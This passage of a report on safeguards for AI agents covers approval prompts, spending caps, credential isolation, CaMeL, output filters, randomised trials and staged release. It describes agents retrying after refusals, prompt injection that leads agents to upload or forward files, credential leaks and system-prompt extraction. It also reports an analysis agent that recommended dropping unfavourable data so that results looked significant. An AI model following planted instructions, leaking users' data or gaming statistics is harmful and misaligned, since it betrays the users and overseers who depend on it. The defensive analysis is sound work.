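Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. If a user refuses 90% of harmful requests and decides on each independently, an agent that makes ten attempts at the same harmful result has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. Auto mode partly addresses this by returning decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

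### Keeping a few approvals and testing them

A company can't prove that a person is in control by showing that the person approved every step. Approval may still stop some harm, but neither the number of clicks nor the approval rate measures how much. Users can't reliably judge this themselves either. Yan also tested a version in which people set rules in advance for spending, messages, deletions and private data. These people chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching requests they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. They saw fewer requests and blocked less overreach overall, but felt no less in control.

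Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, but the result was similar without them. The result casts doubt on the idea that people will judge requests carefully if there are fewer of them. The requests probably also need to be easier to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plan rejections must be about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people don't approve everything by reflex. A plan is easier to understand than a command, though the agent may later depart from the plan.

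Some companies already reserve human approval for a few kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes examples among Anthropic's customers. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode except when the agent works on production infrastructure, where he checks every tool call himself. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts come from Anthropic's marketing and don't show how many harmful requests the customers caught, but reserving human approval for such actions is sensible. Each approval request should state in plain words what will change, who will be affected and whether anyone can undo it.

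The company then needs to find out whether people refuse the harmful requests. Airports face the same problem with X-ray screeners, who may go years without seeing a real bomb. The screening software occasionally adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. An agent developer could test users the same way if they have agreed to occasional tests and approving a planted request has no effect. The planted requests should be as plausible as real mistakes and attacks, and they should be rare, since people are better at spotting things they expect.

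Testing users with planted harmful requests takes far less data than measuring a rare harm in ordinary use. If users refused all 60 independent planted requests, the rule of three would put the approval rate for such requests below 5%. The 60 should come from many users and from both early and late in sessions. The company should also record how many harmless requests the same users refuse, because a user who refuses everything would pass the test. The result wouldn't cover an attacker who can keep rewording a request until someone approves it. If users refuse only one planted request in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the company shouldn't rely on their approval for anything it can't undo.

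## Limits enforced outside the model

A company that can't trust the model or the user to refuse a harmful action can make the action impossible or limit the damage it does. Factories protect workers from industrial robots this way. An engineer who installs a robot arm makes sure that it can't reach anyone, or can't hit them hard enough to injure them, even if its program is wrong. The engineer doesn't try to prove that the program will never swing the arm at someone. The equivalent for an agent is an enforced limit, a restriction that infrastructure outside the model applies whatever the model decides.

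### Keeping a robot arm away from people

The simplest protection is a fence with a gate that cuts the robot's power when it opens. Many factories instead use a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the robot when someone crosses them, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes.

If people have to work next to a moving robot, engineers can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops before the person can touch it. Engineers can also allow contact but limit its force. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, gives formulas and limits for both methods. ISO, the international standards body, has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations (ISO, 2025).

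The specification defines a protective separation distance, the closest a person may be while the robot is still moving dangerously:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table works through an example using the reaction time of 0.10 seconds and stopping time of 0.43 seconds for a robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019). The robot's speed of 0.8 metres per second and the last three allowances are assumptions.

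| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person moves before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.53 s = 0.85 m |
| $S_r$ | How far the robot moves before it reacts | 0.8 m/s × 0.10 s = 0.08 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot moves while braking steadily | 0.4 m/s × 0.43 s = 0.17 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m |
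| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | under 0.001 m |
| $S_p$ | Total | 1.25 m |

The person's own movement makes up about two-thirds of the total distance. If nobody measures how fast people are moving, engineers have to assume 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the distance is under half a metre (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*). They also have to use the worst-case reaction time, not the average. Brakes that stopped this arm in half the time would reduce the distance to 0.82 metres.

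None of the terms describes what the robot's program is meant to do. If a factory replaces the program, or runs one with a serious bug, 1.25 metres will still be enough as long as the arm moves no faster and takes no longer to stop. A heavier tool might lengthen the braking distance, so the engineer would have to recalculate after fitting one.

Force limits rest on similar reasoning. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that engineers turn a limit on the energy of a collision into a limit on speed. If $F_{\max}$ is the largest acceptable force on a part of the body, $k$ is that part's stiffness, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the highest safe speed is

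$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r\,m_h}{m_r+m_h}$$

With a limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and masses of 10 and 40 kilograms, the arm could move at about 0.31 metres per second.

These guarantees apply to an installation, not to a type of robot. ISO points out that a robot handling a hot metal bolt poses a different risk from one handling a large box of tissues. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only an application, not the robot itself, as safe for working with people. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO acknowledges that nobody could list every hazard for every installation.

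The sensors also have to work. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to find people in camera images, which let their robot finish a task up to 15% faster than it did with conventional safety equipment. They describe the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. If the network fails to detect a worker, a correct separation distance won't protect that worker. An agent developer who uses a classifier to decide when a limit applies has the same problem.

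### Limits on an agent's reach

Several common restrictions on agents work without anyone predicting what the model will do.

| Limit | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials kept out of reach | Using or leaking those credentials | Misusing any access the agent does have |
| Network restrictions | Contact with unapproved destinations | Leaks through approved ones |
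| Read-only access | Changes through that connection | Leaks of whatever the agent reads |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | Wrong payments below it |
| Delayed deletion | Immediate permanent loss | Loss that nobody notices in time |

A spending cap has the closest resemblance to the distance formula. If a bank lets an agent pay out at most $r$ a day, the company takes $T_d$ days to notice a problem and $T_s$ days to block the account, the loss can't exceed

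$$L = r\,(T_d + T_s)$$

With a cap of $2,000 a day, a company that takes three days to notice a problem and one more to block it can lose at most $8,000. That maximum is the same whether the cause is an attacker, a misread invoice or a new model. A database could likewise limit an agent to 100 customer records a day, which would reduce the number of people affected by a leak but wouldn't undo the harm to any of them.

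Delayed deletion also works only if someone notices the loss before the delay ends. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay. That would have been long enough for PocketOS, because customers noticed their missing bookings the next morning. A company that lost a volume at 6 pm on a Friday and noticed at 9 am on Monday would be 15 hours too late.

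Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the recovery window covered only deletions made on the website, not those made through the API. The documentation already said that API deletions were permanent. The limit therefore worked for people using the website, but agents mostly use APIs. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has also delayed the deletion of backups, because the old API command had made them appear to be gone too.

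Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach is a stronger protection than any delay, because the agent can't leak credentials it never had. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine gets a temporary token with fewer permissions. Anthropic says the company can revoke this token without affecting the user's own access. Users can also choose whether Cowork may only read a folder, change its files but not delete them, or change and delete them.

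### Separating instructions from data with CaMeL

Planted instructions can still influence which payments an agent makes within a spending cap. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, limits what outside text can make an agent do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3 pm.

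1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but never the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. The interpreter gives the channel's messages to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, in this case an email address.
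4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program derives from the address carries the label too.
5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written in code, which allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in the channel telling the model to forward the company's files. The quarantined model might follow them, but it can only return an address, and the program has no step that forwards files. The attacker could still make it return the wrong address for Bob. A policy against sending messages to addresses found in untrusted text would stop that, but it would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The system then has to either give up on the task or ask the user, who may approve out of habit.

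*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a version of this protection for a formal model of such agents. Its theorem establishes noninterference, meaning that changing the untrusted text can't change anything the system labels as trusted. In its example, planted text can't alter the subject or body of a message, though the recipient's address stays untrusted. The proof requires correct labels and software that matches the formal description. It doesn't depend on how well a language model resists attack, so it still applies when the developer replaces the model.

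The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, or about one-twelfth fewer. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. *ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL and found it significantly slower than simpler safeguards.

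*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for tasks that a model can plan in advance, but an agent that has to do everything on an online to-do list can't plan until it has read the list, which is untrusted text. Better programming won't remove that conflict, so the loss for a particular company could be much larger or smaller than seven percentage points.

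CaMeL also checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail near the end, after its earlier steps are done. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. In a security team's agent, for example, the check could reject any plan that might disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval. The check also considers paths the program would not take, so it may reject some safe plans.

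CaMeL also leaves some routes open. Its designers demonstrated two side channels, which leak information without anyone sending it directly. For instance, if a program requests an outside web page once for each item in a private list, the page's owner can count the items. CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent misleading text, so a poisoned document can produce a false summary that a person then acts on.

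### What a perfect score can prove

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a much simpler limit. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, and had an automated attacker revise its messages over as many as 500 rounds of ten attacks. Five safeguards tested on their own, such as rules against revealing credentials, all suffered a near-total leak after between 39 and 277 rounds. The exception was an output filter, a piece of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing part of the system prompt. It let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks, either alone or in combination with the other safeguards. (The six runs of 5,000 attacks that the paper describes would actually make 30,000.)

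This result is weaker than it looks, because the team's scoring software detected leaks by matching text, much as the filter did. If the model had encoded or paraphrased a secret, both could have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both have this limitation.

The other safeguards also did better together than the headline suggests. When the team combined them without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored only 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so the scoring software found no complete secret in those replies either. In that comparison, the filter added protection for the chatbot's name and fragments of its instructions.

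By the rule of three, no leaks in 15,000 attacks would put the leak rate below 3/15,000, or one in 5,000, but only for more attacks of the same kind from the same attacker. Even that is doubtful, because each round built on earlier ones, so the attacks weren't independent. Asking for the secret in an encoded form is a different kind of attack, and the filter might miss every success. The study also used one model for its main tests and only single messages, not conversations.

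To support the narrower claim that no reply containing a particular string will pass the filter, a developer would only need to read the code and test that every reply goes through the filter, not run 15,000 attacks. That claim, like the robot's separation distance, follows from how the protection works. But it covers only exact copies of the string, so it is safer to keep secrets out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

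Narisetty and colleagues are concerned that researchers have tested safeguards outside the model, including CaMeL, mostly with fixed attacks. Many filters also looked strong against fixed attacks until adaptive attackers broke them. Some designers have attacked their own systems, but independent tests with skilled attackers are scarce. Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo partly fills this gap. Several limits enforced in code mostly held in its tests, but the attacker was fairly weak.

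Narisetty and colleagues also ran a small test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the task requires. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. It targeted the only part of Progent that relies on a language model, the part that writes and updates the rules. This attack may have been a poor one, since it succeeded less often than the standard attack. The researchers call their result preliminary, and they work for a company that builds security tools of this kind.

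Progent's effect on how much work the agent completed varied greatly with the task. On banking tasks, Progent cut successful attacks from 19.0% to 1.9%, and the agent still completed 31.9% of its work. On tasks in the messaging service Slack, successful attacks fell from 58.3% to 10.8%, but completed work fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The banking result is more encouraging because an agent that completes less than half as much work would probably fall for fewer attacks anyway.

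### Boundaries with no physics behind them

A robot's separation distance is dependable partly because how fast people walk doesn't change much, but an agent's boundary depends on software that another company may change, and on someone having understood everything that software permits.

Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork can't work without access to Anthropic's service. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly" and the data still got out. It had thought of its list of approved domains as a list of places the agent could contact. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that address, including storing files in other people's accounts.

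Anthropic's fix checks each request's credential as well as its destination, and rejects any request that doesn't carry the session's own token. The new check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers'. This is a sensible repair, but an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with it. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are enforced from outside the virtual machine, where they would survive such a takeover.

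Anthropic's own code was the part that failed. The widely used isolation software underneath it did not fail, probably because attackers and researchers have been testing that software for years. A small mistake in new code can leave a way past a boundary. For example, if a program checks that a file is in an approved folder before it follows a shortcut, the shortcut can lead to a file outside that folder.

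These failures don't make protection inside the model an adequate substitute. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The request looked like routine work, and Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have done the same. A model that follows its user's wishes has no reason to refuse such a request. All 25 attempts would have failed if the agent had been unable to read the credentials file or if the network had blocked the outside address. Blocking the address would have been the weaker protection, since the attacker might have found an approved service to send the file through.

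Robot builders can't rely on physics alone either. Software measures the separation distance and triggers the brakes, and someone who broke into the controller might be able to change its settings. The 2025 revision of the standard adds cybersecurity requirements for this reason, among others. But an intruder can't change the weight of the arm or the strength of a steel fence, whereas a person with the right access can edit every part of an agent's boundary.

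Narisetty and colleagues cite a test for such boundaries from a 1972 US Air Force study. The mechanism that checks access must apply to every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. Railway's deletion delay failed the first requirement because one route bypassed it. Cowork's filter examined the attacker's upload but applied the wrong rule. A mechanism can meet all three requirements and still enforce a policy that permits the harm.

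### When a boundary deserves trust

Limits enforced outside the model hold up better than any other remedy when attackers adapt and models change. A $2,000 payment cap still applies if the agent is confused, compromised or newly updated, or if it suspects it is being tested. The cap also prevents losses that nobody would have noticed.

Developers can check many of these limits without involving the model. A short script can use the agent's own credentials to try actions the agent shouldn't be able to take, such as making a payment over the cap, deleting a record or sending a file to an unapproved address. If the service rejects each attempt, the developer has direct evidence that the limits block those actions, and can rerun the script in minutes after any change to tools, permissions or services. The script tests only the routes that somebody thought to include, so skilled attackers should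 also look for harmful uses of the actions the limits allow.

A limit has to be tight enough to prevent serious harm. PocketOS's token was restricted only to the company's account, and it covered everything in that account. Similarly, a cap of $50,000 a day gives little protection to a business with $60,000 in the bank. A developer should compare the worst outcome that a limit permits with what the company, its customers and anyone else affected could withstand.

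Agents complete less work under tighter limits, as the results for CaMeL and Progent show, though an agent inside a tight boundary can also run with fewer interruptions. Payments and deletions are the easiest actions to limit because a bank can cap a payment and a service can delay a deletion. Disclosure is harder to limit because, if an agent must read confidential files and write to strangers in the same session, a boundary that permits the work will usually permit some leaks. The company should therefore divide the job so that no agent can do both, or withhold the most sensitive files.

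## Randomised comparisons and staged release in live use

A payment cap limits losses even if nobody measures its effect, but many other safeguards only make harm less likely. Some also make the agent less useful, so a developer needs to know how much harm they prevent in ordinary use. The most direct way to find out is to give the safeguard to a randomly chosen group of users and count the harm both in that group and among the remaining users. Web companies routinely run such comparisons, called A/B tests, to choose between page designs.

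### What random assignment settles

Suppose a developer wants to test a second model that checks an agent's emails before they go out. If users choose whether to switch it on, cautious people will probably do so more often, and they might have had fewer accidents anyway. Random assignment removes this bias, as it does in a phase 3 drug trial. It also evens out differences between the groups in which services the agents are connected to, including services nobody has listed.

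Both groups also do real work, so the developer doesn't have to imitate it in a sandbox. If the underlying model changes halfway through, it changes for both groups, so the comparison stays fair. If people notice only half of the misdirected emails, they miss about the same share in each group, unless the safeguard itself affects what they notice.

The developer can randomise by session or by user. A classifier that works in the background can be on in one session and off in the next. The developer should randomise approval prompts by user, because someone who got tired of them in one session may still be approving them without reading in the next.

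### How many sessions a trial needs

Let $p_1$ be the harm rate without the safeguard and $p_2$ the rate with it. The number of sessions needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two $z$ values set the acceptable risk of error. With 5% two-sided significance, a useless safeguard has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. With 80% power, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. To detect a fall from 1 harm per 10,000 sessions to 0.5, the developer needs

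$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0001+0.00005)}{0.00005^2} \approx 470{,}000$$

sessions in each group. The developer should expect about 47 harms without the safeguard and 24 with it, and the result rests on those 71 or so events. The 2020 trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine likewise enrolled about 43,000 people, but its main result rested on 170 cases of the disease.

The table shows how long the trial would take at two of the session volumes used earlier, if the safeguard halves the harm rate and people notice every harm.

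| Harm rate without the safeguard | Sessions per group | Time at 50,000 sessions a day | Time at 500 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | under a day | 19 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 19 days | 5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 6 months | 52 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 5 years | over 500 years |

A large agent service could therefore finish a trial of a fairly common harm much faster than most drug companies could. Meta's automated code review system has reached a comparable scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system has handled more than 25,000 changes a day, which would add up to 940,000 in about 38 days.

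Agent developers have other advantages. They can search full logs for the cause of each harm, and OpenAI already uses logs of its coding agent's tool calls and approvals to see where a rollout needs tuning. If a safeguard causes trouble, developers can switch it off for everyone in minutes, while a drug may take days to leave a patient's body. They can also replay recorded sessions to see which actions a new safeguard would have blocked, but the replay is reliable only up to the first block, because a live agent would then have tried something else.

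When results arrive quickly, developers may be tempted to stop an experiment as soon as they look good. A developer who checks ten times at equal intervals, and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, has about a 19% chance of approving a useless safeguard or rejecting it as harmful. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps a company's staff analyse experiments. Some staff asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and in several sessions it recommended tricks such as dropping unfavourable days. The paper advises fixing the metrics, success criteria and duration before the experiment begins.

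### Sessions that fail together

The sample-size formula assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions in one organisation share permissions, templates and badly configured services. If a developer assigns whole organisations to one group or the other, it has to multiply the sample by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of sessions in each organisation and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 10,000 sessions in 100 organisations and $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.95$, so the 10,000 sessions count as only about 1,700. More sessions from the same organisations would hardly help. At that correlation, no organisation can count for more than 20 independent sessions, however many it runs, so the developer needs more organisations.

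A correlation of 0.05 is strong for a rare harm. If the usual rate is one in 10,000, then after one harmful session in an organisation, any other session there has about a 5% chance of being harmful too. A chance that high is plausible when the cause is a token with far too much access, but much less plausible when it is an occasional misread date. A developer can estimate the correlation $\rho$ from past incidents, although there may be few of them.

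If whole organisations of 100 sessions each were randomised, the trial above would need about 2.8 million sessions per group instead of 470,000. Randomising users within each organisation avoids most of this increase, because the organisation's weaknesses then affect both groups.

Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same situations. *SEAM* (2026) ran an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through the same potentially harmful situations twice. The agent took the harmful action in about 78% of them each time, and the outcomes matched in 93.5% of cases, compared with the 66% expected by chance. When the model reasoned at length, they matched in 81.3% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The corresponding correlations are about 0.81 and 0.63, so 1,000 runs, ten in each of 100 situations, would count as only about 120 to 150 independent runs.

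In a live trial, both groups usually use the same model, so its weaknesses don't bias the comparison. But the safeguard may work differently with another model, and a million sessions with one model provide little evidence of how. Agents may also act together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, so hundreds of harmful sessions may amount to a single event.

### When one user's safeguard changes another's risk

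Randomising individual users gives a misleading result if protecting one user changes the risk to another, which statisticians call interference. Vaccines are the standard example, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect their neighbours. To measure the full benefit, researchers therefore randomise whole communities. In a trial in Kolkata that Sur and colleagues reported in 2009, 80 neighbourhoods received either a typhoid vaccine or a hepatitis A vaccine. The typhoid vaccine reduced typhoid by 61% among the people who took it and by 44% among their unvaccinated neighbours. Comparing only the vaccinated people with their unvaccinated neighbours would have put the benefit at roughly 30%.

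Criminals can cause interference too. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so stealing any car became riskier. Car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack arrived, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. A trial comparing cars with and without Lojack in the same city could have found no difference in thefts, which would have wrongly suggested that Lojack had no effect.

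Lojack had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford advertised which of its new models had the device. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of those cars fell by about 55%, but that most of this reduction was displaced to cars without Lojack in neighbouring states, especially cars of the same models. Comparing protected cars with the same models across the state border would have overstated Lojack's benefit, because the displaced thefts raised the theft rate in the comparison group.

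The next table applies these patterns to a made-up trial in which attackers would succeed 100 times in each group if nobody had the safeguard.

| How attackers respond | Successes, protected group | Successes, unprotected group | Apparent effect | What the trial misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They avoid protected users | 40 | 160 | 75% lower | The total is still 200 |
| They can't tell who is protected, and many give up | 50 | 50 | None | The total has halved |
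| They ignore the safeguard while it is rare | 10 | 100 | 90% lower | They will try to defeat it once most users have it |

Attackers who plant instructions on a public web page usually can't see which agents have a safeguard, so displacement may be less common than it was with Ford's cars. The last row is the most worrying for agents, because an attacker has little reason to study a safeguard that only 1% of users have, but good reason to buy access and practise once the developer extends it to everyone.

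Agents can also pass harm between groups without any attacker choosing a target. An unprotected agent might copy planted instructions into a shared document that a colleague's protected agent later reads. Randomising whole organisations reduces this problem but brings back the design effect. A developer could also protect no one in some organisations, half the users in others and everyone in the rest, and check whether unprotected users do better when more of their colleagues are protected. None of these designs can contain attackers who reach every organisation through the internet, because such attackers aren't confined to anything like a neighbourhood.

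### The tests that developers have published

No developer seems to have published a randomised trial of an agent safeguard in live use. The published randomised studies were run in simulations, and the published comparisons from live use weren't randomised.

Yan's simulation illustrates why such tests are worthwhile. People who wrote rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), even though writing rules in advance had seemed sensible. Everyone saw the same seven overreaching actions, so the result might not hold for other actions.

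In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people simulated office work with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and randomly assigned each person one of three warnings. Only 8.6% of those who saw a plain disclaimer noticed anything odd, compared with 20.0% of those with a permanent reminder and 25.0% of those with an alert that interrupted their work. The reminder and alert groups had just 60 people each, so the difference between them could easily be chance. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. Measuring only detections would have missed this effect.

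The closest thing to a live test is Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

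The difference may be real, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it flagged in each mode. If it flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (7.2 sessions per 100,000, against 6.3 in manual mode).

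Anthropic later made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, starting on 14 August. It could have run a randomised trial by switching a random half of the accounts a month before the rest. Some users would have changed the setting back, so Anthropic would have had to compare accounts by the default they were given, whatever mode they used. Business customers can also miss the chance to run such a trial, as Garner Health did when it set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees.

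Meta reports that code changes reviewed by its automated system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system handles changes that a risk model has already scored as fairly safe, and Adams and colleagues write that the figure isn't a causal estimate. In their example, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining changes would then have less than one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged ones, even if the automated review did nothing.

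### Widening a release in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a change to a small share of users and extends it to more only if the monitored results stay acceptable. Many developers start with shadow mode, in which the safeguard records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that first runs new controls in shadow mode on real traffic, because enforcing a new rule immediately could block people's work.

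Meta's rollout is a good example of the later stages. One of the main sources of AI-written changes was a tool that works from preset prompts called runbooks. Each runbook had to go 60 days without a production incident before the system could approve its changes automatically. Meta also capped each runbook's daily changes and delayed approved changes so that a person could still reject them. As the rollout went on, Meta relaxed the risk threshold to let more changes through.

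Staged release limits harm effectively, but its early stages provide much weaker evidence that a safeguard is safe. Suppose a developer with 50,000 sessions a day releases a faulty safeguard that causes harm in one session in 1,000. A full release would cause about 350 harms in a week, while a release to 1% of sessions would cause three or four. But even if none of the 3,500 sessions in the smaller release caused harm, the rule of three would only put the harm rate below about one in 1,200. A developer that picks the 1% at random also gets a small randomised trial with little extra work, but many start with employees or volunteers, who may use the agent differently from other users.

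OpenAI first introduced Auto-review among its own staff. In this system, a second agent decides whether the company's coding agent, Codex, may act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it approved 99.1% of these requests in internal use. They measured safety on artificial cases because internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the overeager actions in that set. The live stage showed that the safeguard rarely obstructed Codex, but provided much less evidence that it prevented harm.

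Anthropic's browser agent had a longer staged release. When Anthropic announced a pilot in 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time in tests without safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic compared improved safeguards with the original ones, using an internal attacker that adapted its methods. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announces the full release and justifies it with newer attack tests, in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with all safeguards on. The announcement gives no rate of harm from the pilot. In the newer tests, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, barely fewer than the 17.6% without them. Those safeguards would have protected pilot users poorly if attackers had already had the stronger attacks used in these tests.

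A release stage in which a monitor raises no alerts is especially hard to interpret. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for plausible but false output from an AI agent. Wu wrote down the conditions for switching it on before reading the results from 26 days in shadow mode. The monitor raised no alerts in its first 12 days of full operation. Wu had committed in advance to reporting its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) as undefined in that case, and did so instead of claiming success.

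That caution was justified, because in offline tests the monitor had caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds, and 16 of the 24 past incidents in Wu's records had left nothing for it to read. During development, Wu had also found that the connection meant to put the monitor into full operation did nothing, which would also have kept the monitor silent. Planting a few harmless faults during a quiet stage would at least show whether a monitor is working.

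### Leaving some users without protection

A randomised trial may leave some people without a safeguard that could have protected them. Doctors accept this when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Agent safeguards often meet this condition, because a prompt or filter can block useful work, distract users or make them too trusting. The hospital alert about warfarin delayed treatment for four patients, and researchers discovered this only because they were running a trial. A developer that gives everyone an untested safeguard is also experimenting on its users, but has no comparison group for measuring the safeguard's effects.

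This argument is weaker when the harm can't be undone or falls on people other than the users. A developer that can ask its users to join a trial still can't ask the customers whose records those users' agents might leak. The developer should therefore keep enforced limits in place for both trial groups and test only additional safeguards. It should also agree in advance when to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

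Another option is to compare two safeguards so that every user has one, just as everyone in the Kolkata trial was offered a useful vaccine. This is fairer to users, but the difference between the groups will usually be smaller. If the existing safeguard allows 0.5 harms per 10,000 sessions and the new one 0.4, the developer needs about 7 million sessions in each group, 15 times as many as in the original example. If the developer can't introduce a new safeguard everywhere at once, it can randomise the order in which groups receive it. Everyone gets the safeguard eventually, and the groups still waiting serve as the comparison.

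### Which results to believe

Randomised trials provide the best available evidence about safeguards against frequent, noticeable mistakes that nobody provokes, such as sending an email to the wrong person or overwriting a file. Drug trials work well for common outcomes for the same reasons, and large agent services can run trials faster than drug developers can. Small companies usually can't run their own, so they would do better to rely on a vendor's trial if its participants included organisations like theirs.

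When harm is rare, a null result can wrongly persuade both supporters and opponents of a safeguard that it does not work. In a trial with 50,000 sessions per group, a safeguard that halved a harm rate of one in 10,000 sessions would prevent two or three harms, and the trial would have less than a 20% chance of detecting the effect.

A favourable result can also mislead if it combines different harms. If misdirected emails fell from 45 to 22 while leaks of customer records stayed at two, the total would fall by almost half, but the trial would provide no evidence that the safeguard prevents leaks. Developers should report each kind of harm separately and say which ones the trial was too small to assess.

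A randomised trial gives only weak evidence of whether a safeguard works against attackers, whether it finds a benefit or no effect. This is true even with enough sessions, because attackers can move between the groups or wait until the safeguard is widespread. Developers should still release such safeguards in stages to limit the damage from faults. But they should decide how far to trust a safeguard by having skilled attackers try to break it and by checking what a compromised agent could still do.
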